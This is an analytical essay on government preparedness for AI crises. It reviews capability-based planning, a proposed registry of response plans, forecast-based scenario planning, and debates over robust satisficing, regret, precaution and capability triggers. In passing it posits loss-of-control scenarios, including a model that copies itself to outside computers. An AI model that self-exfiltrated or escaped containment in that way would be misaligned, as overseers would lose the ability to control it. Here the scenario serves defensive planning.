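The water agency had a model that could calculate what each plan would cost in each case, but nobody has a tested model that does the same for AI policy. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) instead uses people's ratings to help work out which capabilities a government should have ready for an AI emergency, such as the ability to cut a dangerous system off from the computers it runs on.

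They argue that governments prepare too narrowly when they rank risks by likelihood and impact. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as with COVID-19. The British assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks below a set likelihood, which could leave out the unfamiliar dangers that AI might bring.

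The team built its scenarios on a grid of four classes of threat (loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks), each with three yes-or-no dimensions. For cyberattacks, these are whether somebody intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the necessary technology, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three dimensions give eight combinations per class, so a full grid would have 32 scenarios, but the paper reports 28 in one place and 29 in another.

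The team listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates. The questions are whether the scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.

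A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Each rule is based on the share of scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions.

| Rule | A scenario counts if the capability... |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
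| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | meets the load-bearing conditions in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

The "no-regret" rule does not measure regret in the sense of the three-policy example, because it never compares a capability with the best alternative.

The team has rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and its own members did the rating. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under every rule except the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in one of the 28 scenarios (4%) and containing deployed systems in nine (32%).

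Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the rankings stay this stable in a full study, a government could act before deciding how much risk to accept. But the five rules are not independent tests, because four of them set the same minimum for effectiveness. The fifth sets a higher minimum and produced a different ranking.

They also found that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the whole response would have only a 28% chance of succeeding. Ranking capabilities one by one is therefore risky, because a government that bought the six highest-ranked ones might still be unable to respond.

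Twelve of the 13 capabilities would usually need preparation before a crisis. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was largest for loss of control, at 62%, and smallest for cyberattacks, at 36%. Mengesha and colleagues treat all these figures as illustrations. A full study of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios would require every rater to make up to five judgements on each of 1,820 pairs. The method also shows which capabilities to have ready but not when to invest in them.

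### Coordinating responses

Several AI developers have published commitments of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help people make biological weapons until specified safeguards are in place. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that these policies focus on preventing harm and neglect how companies, governments and operators of essential services would respond together if prevention failed.

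The triggers apply within one company and usually to one kind of hazard. Mengesha imagines a model that copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself. The existing policies have no explicit trigger for this situation, and a cloud provider that found the copy would not know what the developer planned to do. The people involved might first discuss it during the emergency.

Uncertainty about what others will do can also weaken prevention. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could avoid a shared disaster only if together they contributed enough. When players were unsure where the danger point was, contributions collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate, because each had less reason to contribute once they doubted that the others would.

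Mengesha proposes a registry of responses. A public authority would publish a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. The plans would be revised after drills and real incidents. To discourage empty promises, organisations might have to post a bond that they would lose if they did not follow their plans.

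Two precedents are the international health rules that require countries to report certain outbreaks quickly and the scale nuclear regulators use to classify accidents in a common vocabulary. But AI incidents have less clear boundaries than outbreaks or reactor accidents, and nobody has yet tried the registry. Mengesha accepts that companies might file plans they can't or won't carry out, and that a complete set of filings could create false confidence.

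The policies in that paper date from 2023 to 2025, and one important commitment has since weakened. Mengesha and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 policy makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals. If several companies adopted the same condition, each could wait for the others and none would slow down. A registry would reveal this problem but would not force any company to slow down first.

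### Planning with disputed forecasts

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, advise governments to use forecasts of advanced AI to structure scenarios instead of planning around one expected date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments could likewise prepare for both early and late arrival of advanced AI, paying particular attention to futures that are plausible, serious and poorly covered by existing plans.

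Some investments, such as building the expertise to evaluate new systems, are useful no matter when advanced AI arrives. Others make sense only on certain timelines. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security measures on what AI systems can demonstrably do and basing help for workers on observed job losses. However, a retraining programme takes years to set up, so a government has to start it before the job losses appear.

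They also suggest signs that should prompt a government to reconsider its assumptions, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects unaided or carrying out more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that trigger a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and other milestones without any dramatic change in policy, and it is hard to specify the right response years in advance. Requiring a review when a sign appears would avoid committing a government to the wrong response, though officials could ignore the findings.

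Some policies on RAND's list are less robust than others. Sarma and colleagues say that the United States should support AI innovation continuously, whatever the timeline, partly to keep its lead over other countries. In Future 3, where AI is very hard to control, this policy could do harm by bringing dangerous systems sooner. It also relies on a judgement that American leadership is valuable, which people in other countries may not share.

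### Whether robustness avoids probabilities

Robust satisficing means choosing the policy that is good enough in the widest range of circumstances. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose it as a standard of rational choice for cases where trying to maximise expected value may be self-deceptive.

The philosopher John Broome gives the traditional reply that, even when evidence is poor, people should make their best estimate of the probabilities and choose the policy with the highest expected value. Supporters of robust decision making object that the best policy under one estimate may be terrible under another that the evidence also allows. In the three-policy example, an official who puts p at 2% will choose A, but if p is really 20%, A yields only 16 units on average, while B yields 44.

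Savage pointed out that one can average over uncertainty about a probability. If p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 60%, the overall probability of Future 3 is 30%. C then yields 37 units on average, B yields 33.5 and A loses 11. Someone who accepts this calculation can choose C by expected value, without needing a new rule.

The supporters can refuse to weight the values of p, but then they have to explain what doing well in "more" cases means. Mogensen and Thorstad note that choosing the policy that is good enough in the most futures is equivalent to treating every future as equally likely and choosing the policy most likely to be good enough. The choice therefore depends on how analysts divide up the futures. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners used involved terrorism. A measure that helped only against terrorism could score 80%, while one that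 helped only in the other emergencies could score no more than 20%, even if those emergencies were far more common. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their own set of scenarios contains hidden weights of this kind.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial defence for planners who test a policy against a set of probabilities instead of a set of futures. If the evidence supports only a range, such as the range for black balls in Ellsberg's urn, there may be no single correct probability within it. In that case, the weight a planner gives each value isn't a probability, because it can't be the chance that the value is correct. They doubt that everyone will find this convincing. The defence also doesn't help a planner who counts futures, because exactly one future will happen.

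The objection applies to some uses of robust decision making more than others. Saying that a revised water plan fails in 30 cases instead of 120 gives every case equal weight. But analysts can identify three conditions that cause the plan to fail without estimating how likely they are, and the agency could use them to look for a remedy.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why planners should look for a policy that is good enough rather than one that is best in the widest range of cases. They compare each possible probability to a voter. If p again lies between 0 and 60%, C is best over 56% of that range, B over 39% and A over 5%, so C wins. But if the government instead considers two slightly different versions of C, each best over half of C's part of the range, they get 28% each and B wins, although nobody has learned anything new about B.

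Looking for policies that are good enough avoids this problem. If an average of 30 units is enough, both versions of C meet that standard across the whole range, while B meets it across 56% of the range and A across 25%. But the result depends on the standard. If 45 units were required, C would never meet it and B would do best. A government that can't agree on probabilities may find it just as hard to agree on what is good enough.

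Mogensen and Thorstad argue that the standard should also be a fixed amount, because a policy's regret depends on which other policies are available. Suppose someone adds a policy D that yields 120, 0 and −300. Its worst regret is 330, so nobody who wants the smallest worst regret would choose it. But D raises the best result in Future 1 to 120, which increases C's worst regret to 80. B's worst regret is still 70, so the choice changes from C to B.

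Regret can also hide a catastrophe, because it measures a policy only against the available alternatives. If every policy led to the same disaster, each would have zero regret. The 2003 RAND study on deep uncertainty defended regret by arguing that leaders want to avoid choices that will look foolish beside the alternatives. That may be what leaders want, but a policy that compares well with its alternatives can still leave the public in danger.

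Mogensen and Thorstad accept that other voting methods, which don't need a standard of "good enough", might work even better.

### Resilience, precaution and triggers

People who agree that AI is deeply uncertain can still want very different policies, because each main proposal depends on a further claim about the world.

| Proposal | What it recommends | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Prepare to limit damage and recover from it | Early failures will be survivable, and people will have time to learn from them |
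| Precaution | Restrict or delay AI before anyone has proved it harmful | Some harm is permanent, and waiting reduces the risk without creating comparable dangers |
| Commitments triggered by capabilities | Continue until a test finds a specified dangerous ability, then take the promised action | Tests will find the ability in time, and developers will keep their promises |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They favour measures such as stronger cyber defences, and they oppose limiting powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because a failure at one of them could affect everyone. These measures would be useful in many futures, but uncertainty alone does not justify relying on them, because resilience can't help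 after human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reject published estimates of extinction risk as a basis for policy, yet their own proposal depends on the assumption that extinction is unlikely enough for resilience to be the priority.

The case for precaution is clearest when harm would be permanent and people can learn more by waiting. Suppose that releasing an AI system gains 10 units if it is safe and permanently loses 1,000 if it is not, and that it has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe. Immediate release gains 4.95 units on average. Waiting a year loses 1 unit, but if research in that year shows whether the system is safe, the developer can release it only if it is, and the average gain is 8.95. If people could repair the damage, so that the loss was only 50 units, immediate release would gain 9.7 on average and waiting would be worse. Waiting would also be worse if the research did not show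 whether the system is safe, because releasing it a year later would gain 3.95 on average.

Delay can do more harm than it does in this example. Sarma and colleagues note that badly designed restrictions could concentrate power in a few companies or hold back AI tools for defence. They also warn that the possibility of catastrophe can seem to justify almost any amount of spending on safety. Advocates of precaution therefore have to show that a particular restriction would reduce a particular danger, and consider what it might make worse.

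Commitments that take effect when a model reaches a given capability do not require anyone to predict when a danger will appear, but they rely on tests, which can miss dangerous abilities. Mengesha and colleagues add that developers' thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. If tests found a danger in time in 80% of cases and developers acted on 80% of those findings, the commitments would work in 64% of cases. That might be acceptable if people could recover from the harm, but it would be poor protection against permanent harm.

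A government can use different approaches for different harms. A company can replace stolen passwords, so resilience and triggers may be enough for many cyberattacks. Nobody can recall an engineered virus once it has spread, which makes the case for precaution much stronger. Loss of control over AI is harder to classify, because researchers such as Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree about whether people would get a second chance after a first failure.
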